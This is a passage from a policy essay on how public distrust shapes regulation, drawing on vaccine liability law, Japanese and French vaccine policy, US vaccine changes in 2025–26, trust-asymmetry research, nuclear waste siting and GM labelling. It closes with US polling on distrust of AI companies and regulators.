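The Act left it unclear whether a family could sue a company for failing to design a safer vaccine. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP dose in 1992, at six months old, and was left with a lasting disability. Her parents filed a claim in 1995, a month after the government had removed her condition from the injury table, and a special master rejected it. They then sued Wyeth, which had taken over Lederle, arguing that the company could have sold a safer version.

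In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to two. The case depended on a clause that protects a company when side effects were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and came with proper warnings. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the clause mentions preparation and warnings but not design, so a family cannot sue over design. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that a side effect isn't unavoidable if a safer design would have avoided it. She thought the ruling left nobody responsible for making companies keep up with the science.

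Each side can find some support in the history of the whooping-cough vaccine. Japan switched in 1981 to an "acellular" version, which contains only parts of the bacterium and causes fewer reactions. American babies did not routinely get one until the second half of the 1990s. Critics can reasonably say that a maker with no fear of design lawsuits had less reason to hurry. But American makers did switch, even with the shield. The newer vaccine also turned out to protect children for a shorter time, so a jury in the 1980s could have punished a company for keeping the more effective design.

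### How the shield became a reason for distrust

The 1986 liability shield kept vaccines on the market, but it also gave people a new reason to distrust their makers. *Repeal the 1986 Vaccine Injury Law* (2026), a petition by the Vaccine Safety Research Foundation, which campaigns against the shield, argues that "no product that is truly safe should require blanket legal immunity." It adds that the shield removes a fundamental incentive for safety testing and that restoring liability would strengthen public trust.

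The first of these arguments is wrong about why the immunity exists. DTP makers left the market because they could not afford the lawsuits, most of which were about brain damage that the vaccine did not cause. The immunity is also narrower than the petition implies. Once a family had been through the compensation programme, it could still sue a company that contaminated a batch, as Cutter did, or that hid evidence of danger from regulators. The FDA still decides what testing a vaccine needs before sale.

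The argument about incentives is better. Fear of lawsuits makes companies careful in ways that regulators may not think to require, and since 2011 no court has examined whether a vaccine could have a safer design. Government agencies were supposed to fill that gap and partly failed. The 1986 Act told the health secretary to promote safer vaccines through a special task force and report to Congress every two years. The health department disbanded the task force in 1998, and in 2018 it admitted in a lawsuit that it could find none of the reports. The public had given up some of its right to sue partly in return for that work, though the failure doesn't mean vaccines were unsafe.

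Critics also object that the health department recommends vaccines, promotes them and opposes injured people's claims. Any public compensation fund has some conflict of interest like this, though Congress could have assigned a separate body to contest claims.

Their strongest complaint concerns COVID-19 vaccines. A 2005 law lets the health secretary shield makers from lawsuits during an emergency. Injured people must instead apply within one year to a much less generous fund, with no court hearing. Malone reports that the fund has compensated fewer than one in a hundred of the COVID-19 vaccine claims it has decided. He is not a neutral source, since the present health secretary appointed him to the government's vaccine committee, but people did lose the right to sue and got very little in exchange.

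No one can know what would have happened without the 1986 liability shield, but the argument that the vaccine supply would have failed is persuasive. Two of the three makers had already left the market, the last could not meet demand, and its insurers had good reason to fear large claims. This supports giving vaccine makers some protection from lawsuits, but it doesn't settle whether that protection has to cover design defects or whether the compensation fund should pay more readily. Proposals to shield AI companies from lawsuits raise similar questions.

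### Japan stops recommending the HPV vaccine

The human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer. Japan added the HPV vaccine to its national programme in April 2013, but in June the health ministry stopped actively recommending it after news reports that some vaccinated girls had developed chronic pain and difficulty walking. The vaccine remained legal and free for girls who asked for it, but local governments stopped sending invitations. Coverage fell from about 70% among girls born in the mid-1990s to less than 1% among those born a few years later.

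The ministry's own experts found no evidence in 2014 that the vaccine had caused the symptoms. Researchers in Nagoya then compared about 30,000 young women and found that vaccinated women were no more likely than unvaccinated women to have any of 24 symptoms. A Swedish study later found that women vaccinated before age 17 had 88% less cervical cancer. The ministry nevertheless did not resume its recommendation until April 2022. Researchers estimated in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2020 that the missed vaccinations up to 2019 would eventually cause about 5,000 deaths.

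Japanese officials had particular reasons to be cautious. In 1992 the Tokyo High Court held the government responsible for injuries from compulsory vaccination. The government did not appeal, and in 1994 Japan made vaccination voluntary. A court also convicted a former health ministry official for failing to stop the use of HIV-contaminated blood products. Officials could therefore expect more blame for a girl who fell ill after a recommended vaccine than for a woman who got cancer twenty years later. In 2016 dozens of young women sued the government and the two makers, which probably made it harder to reverse the decision.

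Japan had made a similar mistake in 1975, when it suspended the whooping-cough vaccine after two babies died. Cases of whooping cough rose from 393 in 1974 to more than 13,000 in 1979, and deaths rose from none to 41.

Distrust therefore changed the policy in Japan without making the rules stricter. The makers could still sell the vaccine and parents could still choose it, but almost no parents did once the ministry stopped recommending it.

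### France makes more vaccines compulsory

The French had at least as much reason for distrust. In 1998 the government suspended hepatitis B vaccination in schools over a suspected link with multiple sclerosis, which later research did not confirm. In 2009 it ordered 94 million doses of swine flu vaccine, but fewer than one person in ten took it. Soon afterwards the public learned that the company Servier had sold a diabetes drug, Mediator, that damaged the heart. In a 2016 survey of 67 countries, 41% of French respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe, the highest share of any country surveyed and about three times the average.

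France responded to distrust of vaccines by making more of them compulsory. Only the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and polio had been required. In January 2018 the government added those against whooping cough, *Haemophilus influenzae* type b, hepatitis B, pneumococcal disease, meningitis C, measles, mumps and rubella. Children born from then on needed all eleven to attend a nursery or school.

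A lawsuit by people who objected to the extra vaccines helped bring this about. Drug companies had come to sell the three compulsory vaccines only in combination with others, so parents could obey the law only by accepting vaccines it did not require. In February 2017 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, gave the health minister six months to make the three available separately. The government could either force the companies to supply a vaccine that few doctors wanted or make the other vaccines compulsory too, and it chose to make them compulsory. Measles outbreaks since 2008, which had killed at least ten people, gave it a good public argument for doing so.

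A citizens' consultation in 2016 had also recommended making vaccination compulsory temporarily, but with an exemption for parents who still refused. The government left the exemption out. Coverage rose quickly, and the share of babies with a first dose against meningitis C roughly doubled. In 2025 France extended the requirement to more types of meningitis.

The French and Japanese governments faced similar distrust of a vaccine that scientists considered safe, and each did what its existing law made easiest. France already had compulsory vaccination, so extending it was a small legal step. Japan had ended compulsory vaccination 19 years before the HPV scare.

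### US changes since 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a critic of vaccines, now runs the US health department. In June 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on who should get which vaccine. Insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends. Kennedy said the committee would "no longer function as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider. His department said the dismissals were meant to restore public trust.

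Over the following months, the new committee made three votes that doctors' groups later challenged in court:

- Flu vaccines should not contain thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative that studies have not found to be harmful.
- Doctors and patients should decide individually about COVID-19 vaccines, which the committee had previously recommended as routine.
- Parents should decide individually whether to give a newborn the hepatitis B vaccine if the mother has tested negative for the virus.

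In January 2026 the CDC went further and, without consulting the committee, cut the number of diseases for which it recommended routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Children could still get vaccines such as those for rotavirus and flu if a doctor and parent agreed. The cuts included hepatitis B and meningitis, two of the diseases for which France had made vaccination compulsory.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the January changes, the committee's votes and 13 of Kennedy's appointments while the case continued (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He found that only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines, even on the most generous reading. The government normally took about two years to choose members, but Kennedy announced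 his first replacements two days after the dismissals. Murphy concluded that the government had probably broken a law requiring advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and had wrongly bypassed the committee in January. His ruling concerned how officials made the decisions, not the safety of any vaccine.

The government appealed only the part of the ruling about the appointments, not the parts about the schedule and the votes (Raymond, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, 2026). Its lawyers argued that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system" (Woodward and Zorn, *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, 2026). At the October hearing, the chief appeals judge said that Murphy's order did not explain why he could block the appointees. The committee had not met since March.

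President Trump tried another route in May 2026, ordering the CDC to align its recommendations with those of other rich countries, but the recommendations from before June 2025 remained in force, according to CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*. An August order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), itself set out a list of 11 diseases. It also called for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots once companies sell them in the United States, and for giving childhood vaccines at separate visits where feasible. The Attorney General is to support lawsuits against states whose school requirements conflict with religious freedom or parental authority.

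There is no good scientific reason to split the MMR vaccine. Decades of research show that it is safe and effective (Scientific American, *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule*, 2026). Studies over decades have also found no link between childhood vaccines and autism, including one in Denmark that followed more than 650,000 children. Splitting the vaccine would leave children unprotected against some of the three diseases while they waited for the next shot. In 2025 the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years, and three people died.

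Kennedy has also used the 1986 Act to pressure doctors. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule in August 2025, he warned that recommendations that differ from the CDC's "are not shielded from liability". The Act's protection depends on whether a vaccine is on the injury table, not on whether a doctor follows the CDC's schedule. But the health secretary can change the table by regulation, so doctors had some reason to worry.

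In October 2026 Kennedy announced a programme on vaccine injuries, with a new NIH clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better monitoring could help settle disputes about safety. But paying doctors for reports will increase the number of reports even if vaccines cause no more injuries than before, so researchers will need to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people before concluding anything from a rise.

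Kennedy justified the changes by pointing to the influence of drug companies, but the changes have mostly affected advisers, doctors and parents. The companies were still shielded from liability in late 2026.

### Trust in vaccines, companies and agencies

Opinion polls show that Americans can distrust drug companies and still trust vaccines. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 88% of US adults thought the benefits of the MMR vaccine outweighed its risks, the same share as in 2019. That year, Gallup found that only 18% had a positive view of the pharmaceutical industry and 60% had a negative one. At least 70% of adults must therefore have thought the vaccine was worth having without having a positive view of the industry that makes it.

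The questions are not strictly comparable, since a person can dislike the industry for its prices and still believe its safety data. But distrust of companies is a poor predictor of whether someone will accept a vaccine. For most parents, the person who recommends it matters more. In polls by the health policy organisation KFF, about eight in ten Americans say they trust their own doctor for information about vaccines.

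In KFF's polls, the share of adults who trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for vaccine information fell from 63% in September 2023 to 50% in September 2025 and 47% in January 2026. Most of the fall since Kennedy took office was among Democrats, many of whom had trusted the agency before he changed it. Replacing the advisers did not restore public trust, at least in the first months. It may have reassured some people who already distrusted the agency, but it led more people to stop trusting it.

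Support for requiring vaccines has fallen more than confidence in them. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought schools should require the MMR vaccine fell from 82% in 2019 to 70% in 2023. Some people who think a vaccine is safe evidently doubt the government's right to require it.

### What decides the result

The level of public distrust in vaccines doesn't predict what a government will do. French distrust was among the highest ever recorded, and compulsion followed. In the United States, most people supported the MMR vaccine and school requirements, yet the federal government tried to cut back its recommendations. Newsday reports that activists in the "medical freedom" movement, who oppose vaccine requirements, were thrilled by Kennedy's early changes, but that by March 2026 the White House seemed to want a less contentious health agenda before the midterm elections. This suggests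 that an organised minority mattered more than general opinion, as the interests-and-institutions view would predict.

Whether officials think the country can do without the product seems to matter most. European governments stopped approving GM crops without causing food shortages. Congress could not let the supply of whooping-cough vaccine fail, because babies would have died. French ministers had seen measles return. Officials who want a product to stay in use tend to protect its makers or compel people to use it, while those who doubt it, or fear blame for recommending it, tend to withdraw their support.

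The effect of distrust also depends on how it reaches officials. American parents sued companies, which could stop selling the vaccine, so Congress limited the lawsuits. Japanese families could sue the state, and officials protected themselves by saying less. A French court told the government to change either the market or the law. In the United States after 2025, a critic of vaccines gained control of the agencies.

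Neither factor explains everything. Japan's ministry knew that cervical cancer kills and still waited almost nine years, probably because the deaths were decades away and nobody could name the victims. Five cases are also too few to prove a pattern, particularly when the explanation was developed after the events.

Repealing the American liability shield would test whether vaccine makers still need it. If lawsuits drove companies out in the 1980s, repeal should drive them out again, starting with the makers of cheap vaccines that only one or two companies supply. If supply held up for several years, the critics who say the industry no longer needs the protection would be right.

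## What has rebuilt trust after it was lost

Governments have tried to regain trust by splitting agencies in two, labelling products, publishing safety studies and giving towns the right to refuse a facility. Researchers disagree about whether these measures can work. Some think trust is so much easier to lose than to regain that distrust is nearly permanent. Others think people will trust an institution again when it gives them good reason to. If distrust is permanent, a government should hand the work to a new body, because reforming the old one would not restore trust.

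### The asymmetry principle

The argument that distrust is nearly permanent starts with Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, the claim that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic described how 103 people rated 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant by how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Some items were good news, such as the plant keeping careful records, and others were bad news, such as its records being poor.

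Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, averaged people's ratings of how much different news about a nuclear plant would change their trust, on a scale from −7 to 7. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points, and good news raised it by 3.07. The most damaging news was that managers had falsified records. The most helpful was that a local board had the authority to close the plant. Of the good news, giving money to local charities helped least.

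Slovic's explanation is that bad events, such as accidents and lies, are definite and easy to report, while a day without problems isn't news. People also tend to find bad news more believable than good news, and distrustful people avoid the contact that might change their minds.

The asymmetry can also be perfectly reasonable. Suppose that honest managers have a records scandal in 1% of years. Dishonest managers have one in 20% of years, because they usually get away with it. You are 90% sure that your local managers are honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. After a scandal, the odds become

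9 × (0.01 / 0.20) = 0.45

or a 31% chance that they are honest. Each year without a scandal then multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.80, or about 1.24, so you need about fourteen clean years to become as confident as you were before.

If an inspector starts checking the records and would catch dishonest managers in 80% of years, a clean year multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.20, or about 5, and two clean years are enough. Trust therefore recovers slowly partly because people can see so little. A procedure that makes misconduct easier to detect should speed recovery, as long as people trust the inspector.

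### Prior beliefs and the type of hazard

Bad news may have had more effect in Slovic's study because many people already disliked nuclear power and it confirmed what they thought. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested this in a survey of 396 Britons about GM food. Bad news had more effect overall, but people with clear views for or against GM food interpreted events to fit those views. Among people with intermediate views, bad news still counted for more. This is discouraging for governments, because these are the people they have the best chance of persuading.

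*New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys in which people who already trusted the managers of nuclear plants gained more trust from good news than others did.

The effect of news on trust also depends on the industry. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, gave people similar news about nuclear power and about drug companies, which the participants viewed less negatively. The tendency for bad news to lower trust more than good news raises it was weaker for drug companies, and their good policies raised trust more than their bad policies lowered it. This result probably depends on the industry's reputation at the time, so it might not hold now in the United States, where few people think well of drug companies.

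White and Eiser also separated single events from policies, meaning rules that govern many future events. In their experiment on nuclear power, which used a scale up to 3, the average changes in trust were:

| | Good news raised trust by | Bad news lowered trust by |
|---|---|---|
| Single event | 0.83 | 1.55 |
| Policy | 1.69 | 1.68 |

A good policy raised trust as much as a bad policy lowered it, and twice as much as a single good event did. An agency that wants people's trust should probably adopt a rule that binds it instead of publicising a success. But the study's participants were reacting to imaginary news, and people may be poor at predicting how they would react to real news.

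People reacted less strongly to the Chernobyl accident than the asymmetry principle might suggest. Eiser and his colleagues surveyed the same people about nuclear power shortly before the accident in 1986 and again afterwards. Opposition to a nuclear plant about 16 km away grew only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes were still a good guide to their later ones. This suggests that a single reform probably won't change attitudes much either.

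Britain in the late 1990s is a better test of whether trust can recover. In three European surveys, interviewers asked people which organisations they trusted to tell the truth about modern biotechnology. James and Marks (2006), in *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers*, calculated the share of Britons who named industry, universities or government. It fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, as the asymmetry principle predicts, but then rose to 50% by 2002, more than reversing the loss in the same length of time.

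More bad news had come in between, when Britons learned in May 2000 that farmers had unknowingly sown unapproved GM oilseed rape on up to 600 farms. But press coverage had peaked in 1999 and then became more positive. James and Marks think knowledge of science also helped people regain trust, though knowledge and the other factors they considered together explained at most a tenth of the differences between people who trusted and everyone else.

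Each survey sampled different people, and "biotechnology" includes medicine. Universities were the most trusted of the three, so someone who doubted every seed company could count as trusting. The figures still make it hard to believe that a whole population's distrust is permanent.

### Separating the promoter from the regulator

One common reform is to take regulation away from the body that promotes the technology. The US Atomic Energy Commission both regulated and promoted nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation in 1975, and a separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and promotion.

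Creating a separate nuclear regulator did little for trust. Much of the new commission's staff came from the old one. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry concluded that the old commission's attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced how the new one regulated. Ten years later, Nevadans trusted the commission about as little as they trusted the Department of Energy. Congress or a president can also weaken the separation between promotion and regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

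In 1991 Energy Secretary James Watkins appointed a task force to advise on how the Department of Energy could earn public trust in its handling of radioactive waste. In 1993 the task force concluded that the distrust was not irrational, that it would last a long time, and that several energy secretaries in a row would have to work at reducing it. It also concluded that the department would have to do things that a trusted organisation could skip, such as involving outside groups early, keeping a permanent presence near its sites, and changing an agreement only through an open process that both sides had accepted beforehand.

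In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed more than 200 nuclear tests that the government had kept secret, and she promised to release records of radiation experiments on people. The task force wanted this kind of candour, but the disclosures were also more bad news about the department. Nine years later, the department recommended Yucca Mountain over Nevada's objections, so Nevadans never saw it follow the task force's advice for long.

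Britain's Food Standards Agency, which began work in April 2000, is a more promising case. The agriculture ministry that mishandled mad cow disease had been responsible for both the farming industry and food safety. The new agency could publish its advice to ministers, and its board met in public. In the agency's own surveys in the early 2020s, roughly three-quarters of people who knew something about it trusted it to do its job.

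The agency opened in the middle of the rebound that James and Marks found, but probably caused little of it. Trust in industry and universities also rose, which a new food regulator would not explain. Less alarming news coverage might explain all three increases.

In 2002 the EU created the European Food Safety Authority to give scientific advice independently of the Commission, but governments that opposed GM crops questioned its integrity too. Its independence from industry also remained in question. In 2012 the chair of its management board resigned to run an institute that food and chemical companies helped to fund. Campaigners had complained about her links with the institute for years.

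### Labels and published safety studies

Seed companies long argued that labels would frighten people by suggesting that GM food was dangerous. Researchers had a chance to test this in Vermont, where a labelling law took effect on 1 July 2016. Congress overrode the law later that month, but many labels stayed on the shelves for months afterwards.

Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined surveys of 7,871 people in Vermont and the rest of the country. They used a difference-in-difference method, which compares the change in Vermont with the change elsewhere, so that a national shift in opinion doesn't look like an effect of the labels. These are the average scores, from 1 (most favourable) to 5 (least favourable):

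| | March 2014 | March 2015 | March 2016 | November 2016 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.74 | 3.78 | 4.01 | 3.47 | 3.72 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.19 | 3.34 | 3.16 | 3.36 | 3.19 |

Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 afterwards, while elsewhere it rose from 3.23 to 3.27. The difference between the two changes is −0.28, or about 7% of Vermont's starting level. Kolodinsky and Lusk's headline estimate is much larger, a 19% reduction, because it comes from a version of the analysis that allows Vermont and the rest of the country to have different trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels appeared, and this version assumes it would have kept rising without them.

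That assumption is doubtful. Opposition was unusually high in March 2016, when Vermonters were arguing with Congress over their law, and might have fallen anyway once the argument ended. By March 2017 it was almost exactly where it had been three years earlier. The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients, while other Americans said how worried they were that GM food would harm their health. The comparison works only if answers to both questions would have moved together without labels, which is hard to check when only one state adopted them.

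Kolodinsky and Lusk's study is good evidence that simple labels did not frighten people, but weaker evidence that labels reassured them. They couldn't tell whether any improvement came from trust or from a feeling of control. A shopper who can avoid GM food has less need to trust the company that makes it. In Britain, Poortinga and Pidgeon identified labels as one of the conditions for trust, along with public consultation, making companies liable for damage, and a test that detects GM produce.

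The EU tried a different kind of disclosure after more than a million people signed a petition against the weedkiller glyphosate in 2017. They complained, among other things, that regulators relied on unpublished studies paid for by manufacturers. Since March 2021, a regulation passed in 2019 has required companies to tell the European Food Safety Authority about safety studies when they commission them, so that they can't quietly drop one with an unwelcome result. The authority also publishes the studies companies submit, apart from confidential details.

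This should make a clean record more informative, as the inspector does in the earlier example. It may not change many minds, because most people will rely on what scientists and campaigners tell them about a toxicology study rather than read it. In 2023 EU governments still couldn't agree on whether to renew the approval of glyphosate, and the Commission renewed it without them. The manufacturers had applied before the new rules took effect, so the case is a poor test of those rules.

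There is some evidence that openness helps build trust when people deal directly with whoever manages the risk. Conchie and Burns (2008), in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organisations*, ran an experimental survey of 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work was important for building trust in those who managed them. Their results also supported the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to lose than to gain. The finding about openness may not apply to GM food, because most shoppers never meet a food regulator, whereas nurses deal with their managers every week.

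### Consent and the right to withdraw

Slovic's participants responded best to a local board that could close the plant. Consent-based siting gives a community similar power by letting it refuse a facility or withdraw later. Finland, Sweden and Canada have all used some form of this approach to find a site for nuclear waste.

Finnish municipalities have been able to veto nuclear facilities since 1987. Posiva, a company owned by two power companies, proposed burying nuclear waste at Olkiluoto in the municipality of Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The council approved the plan by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and parliament did so by 159 to 3 in 2001. The repository had not opened by October 2026, but The Algoma News' *Handle With Care* (2026) reported that it was expected to be the first in the world to operate.

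Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, drilled test holes without local consent in the early 1980s, and protesters blocked the drilling in several places. In 1992 it invited municipalities to volunteer. Two in the far north, Storuman and Malå, allowed preliminary studies and then held referendums on whether to go further. In Storuman, 71% voted against it in 1995, and in Malå, 54% did so in 1997. SKB left both places.

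SKB, Sweden's nuclear waste company, then concentrated its search for a repository site on municipalities that had nuclear facilities or were close to them. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, which already had three reactors. Östhammar's council approved the repository by 38 votes to 7 in 2020. The government gave its permission in 2022, and SKB began building in January 2025.

Canada started again after a federal panel concluded in 1998 that the public did not support burying the waste, even though the idea seemed technically sound. In 2010 the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a nonprofit that the waste producers set up, began looking for a site. The Lake of the Woods District Stewardship Association's *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation–Ignace area selected for Canada’s deep geological repository* (2025) describes its promise that the project would go only to an area with "informed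 and willing hosts". Twenty-two communities expressed interest, and by 2020 the NWMO was considering two areas in Ontario:

- **South Bruce**, a farming municipality near a large nuclear power station, held a referendum in October 2024. About 51% voted yes, a majority of 78 votes.
- **Ignace**, a small town in the north-west with no reactor anywhere near it, held a poll in April 2024 in which 77% were in favour. The nearby Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted that November to continue.

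The NWMO chose the site near Ignace. Its page *Regulatory process* states that the town and the First Nation agreed in November 2024 to enter the regulatory phase as potential hosts, which is not final consent to a repository.

The site is 43 km from Ignace and 21 km from the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* (2026). Other communities think the project concerns them too, and Link2Build's *Ontario’s proposed nuclear waste repository must obtain consent* (2026) reports that it is still deeply contentious with other First Nations. Whether a project has consent depends on who counts as the host, and the developer has an interest in keeping that group small.

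In March 2026 the federal agency decided that the project needed a further assessment. In September the government gave notice that it might name the repository a project of national interest (Hutka, *Ottawa Flags Ignace Nuclear-Waste Repository as Possible National-Interest Project*, 2026). This status is meant to speed up federal approval. The city of Dryden asked the government to refuse it (nuclear-news, *Canada*, 2026), and the public can comment until 15 January (NetNewsLedger, *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment*, 2026). The 1993 task force warned the US Department of Energy against changing an agreement without an open process. Canadians who agreed to the project under one procedure could reasonably object to another, even if the faster approval were just as careful.

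Ontario is a clearer example of a developer keeping its word. Ontario Power Generation, a public company that owns most of Canada's used nuclear fuel, promised not to build a separate repository for waste less radioactive than the fuel without the support of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation. In January 2020 about 85% of the nation's voters rejected the repository, and the company dropped the project. This gave people elsewhere in the province some evidence that the company would accept a refusal.

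A town's agreement to host a nuclear waste repository is weak evidence that people there trust the developer. A town that can withdraw has less to lose if the developer lets it down, so it may agree while remaining suspicious. Consent may work mainly because it reduces people's need to trust the developer.

### Outside access to vaccine safety data

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a database the CDC shares with private health plans, covered more than 7 million people by 2005. For its first decade, outside researchers could use it only by working with a scientist from the CDC or the health plans.

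The CDC created a programme to share data with outside researchers in 2002, partly in response to pressure from Congress. The Institute of Medicine reviewed it in 2005 and found that it did not amount to true data sharing. Outsiders with a new hypothesis could use only automated records from before 2001, not the better data that insiders had checked against patients' charts. The public also couldn't tell how the CDC chose its own studies or whether its researchers kept to their plans. Critics had complained that CDC researchers changed the plan of a study of the preservative thimerosal, and that vaccine makers' representatives attended a meeting to review it.

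The Institute of Medicine thought there were legitimate reasons for concern and recommended two independent groups. One would advise on what to study. It would include campaigners and manufacturers, and its members could have open conflicts of interest because it would work in public. The other, whose members would have as few conflicts of interest as possible, would judge outsiders' proposals, oversee changes to the CDC's own studies and advise on when to publish early findings.

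By then only one outside group had used the programme. NBC DFW reports that Mark and David Geier, a father and son who blamed vaccines for autism, were among the first to get access. They had permission to study side effects of the whooping-cough vaccine. Kaiser Permanente, one of the health plans, complained that they had compared autism rates instead, had tried to combine files in a way that put patients' privacy at risk, and had tried to remove files, and it suspended their access. The Geiers denied the accusations and told anti-vaccine conferences that the CDC was restricting their work.

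Opening the data did not end the claims of concealment. In 2023, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. was still accusing the CDC of hiding the data. In March 2025, after Kennedy had become health secretary, the CDC's acting director wrote that David Geier "needs access" to the database, according to a memo from the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health policy. Soon afterwards, two of Kennedy's allies claimed that the CDC had scattered the data to keep his team from using it. A CDC spokesperson said the handling of the data had not changed in the previous year. The health plans have kept the records on their own servers since 2001.

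This case shows that access to data will not satisfy people who treat every obstacle as proof of a cover-up, but it is a poor test of access in general. The programme was narrow, its best-known users were committed opponents of vaccines, and most parents have probably never heard of the database. A better test would have critics and CDC scientists agree on a method, and on what each result would mean, before anyone saw the data. If critics then rejected a result they had agreed to accept, or if the CDC refused to take part, undecided parents could take that into account when deciding whom to trust.

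### Whether the measures built trust or found it

Reforms may appear to work simply because governments tried them where people already trusted the authorities. Finns and Swedes have some of the highest levels of trust in government in the world, so their repositories can't show that consent would have worked in Nevada. The waste cases at least allow a rough comparison between communities that could refuse and those that couldn't:

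| | Could refuse | Could not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear industry nearby | Eurajoki and Östhammar accepted; South Bruce accepted narrowly | Nye County, Nevada, was divided |
| No nuclear industry nearby | Storuman and Malå refused; Ignace accepted | The rest of Nevada was strongly opposed |

The Swedish results suggest that familiarity with nuclear power mattered more than procedure. SKB gave Storuman and Malå the right to refuse and they used it, while a town with reactors said yes. Canada doesn't fit this pattern, because Ignace was far more enthusiastic than South Bruce, which is more familiar with nuclear power. The procedure may explain Ignace's enthusiasm, but so may money. The NWMO offered the town about C$170 million over several decades, and a town of about 1,200 people has few other prospects of that size. Cash offers failed in Nevada, but they were hypothetical and came with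 a site that Congress had already chosen.

To find out whether a procedure builds trust, researchers need to measure trust before and after it, in places that went through it and in similar places that didn't. Towns that volunteer are hard to compare with others because they probably trust the developer more to begin with. Canada offers a way round this because all 22 communities volunteered, and the NWMO rejected some of them for their rock, which has nothing to do with how their residents felt. Researchers could compare those towns with the ones that stayed in the process longer. If trust in the NWMO rose much more in the towns that stayed, the years of meetings and the right to withdraw probably helped. If trust was high from the start in both groups and hardly changed, the NWMO mostly found people who were already willing.

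The same method could test whether creating a new regulator raises trust. Researchers could compare trust in Britain's food regulator before and after 2000 with trust in a regulator the government did not change, such as the one for medicines. If both rose equally, the cause was probably better news generally rather than the reform. Without such a comparison, the Food Standards Agency's good ratings show that an agency created after a scandal can have the public's trust twenty years later, but not that separating it from the agriculture ministry was the reason.

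## Distrust of frontier AI developers and its effect on rules

Most Americans doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly, and an even larger share doubt that their government can regulate it. How these doubts affect the rules probably depends on which earlier technology AI resembles. If AI is like GM crops, people will reject a product they see no use for, and governments will stop approving it. If it is like nuclear waste, people will fight over where to put the facilities, and new federal rules will reassure few of them. If it is like vaccines, officials will decide that the country can't do without the technology and will protect its makers.

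### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

In a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) asked separately about companies and the government. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey with Bentley University about businesses in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* report what people want the government to do.

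| Source | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had not too much or none |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same people | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% had not too much or none |
| Gallup | US adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% had "a lot" or "some" |
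| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adult citizens, February–March | Whether the government has done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65% said too little |
| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, July | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

None of these questions mentions a frontier developer such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and "businesses" could include a bank that uses AI to assess loans. The questions also don't cover whether people expect companies to mislead or harm them, so the answers probably overstate distrust. The Rutgers researchers used a non-random online sample, though they weighted it to match the population.

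The Pew and Annenberg interviews began on the same day. If both results hold for the same population, at least 32% of Americans (67 + 65 − 100) think the government has regulated AI too little and have little confidence in its ability to regulate it. In Aghion and colleagues' model, people may want rules even from officials they distrust if they expect worse from business. A simpler explanation is that some people lack confidence in the government because it hasn't regulated AI.

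Distrust of the regulator also depends on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Overall distrust of companies was 59% in both years, although it rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

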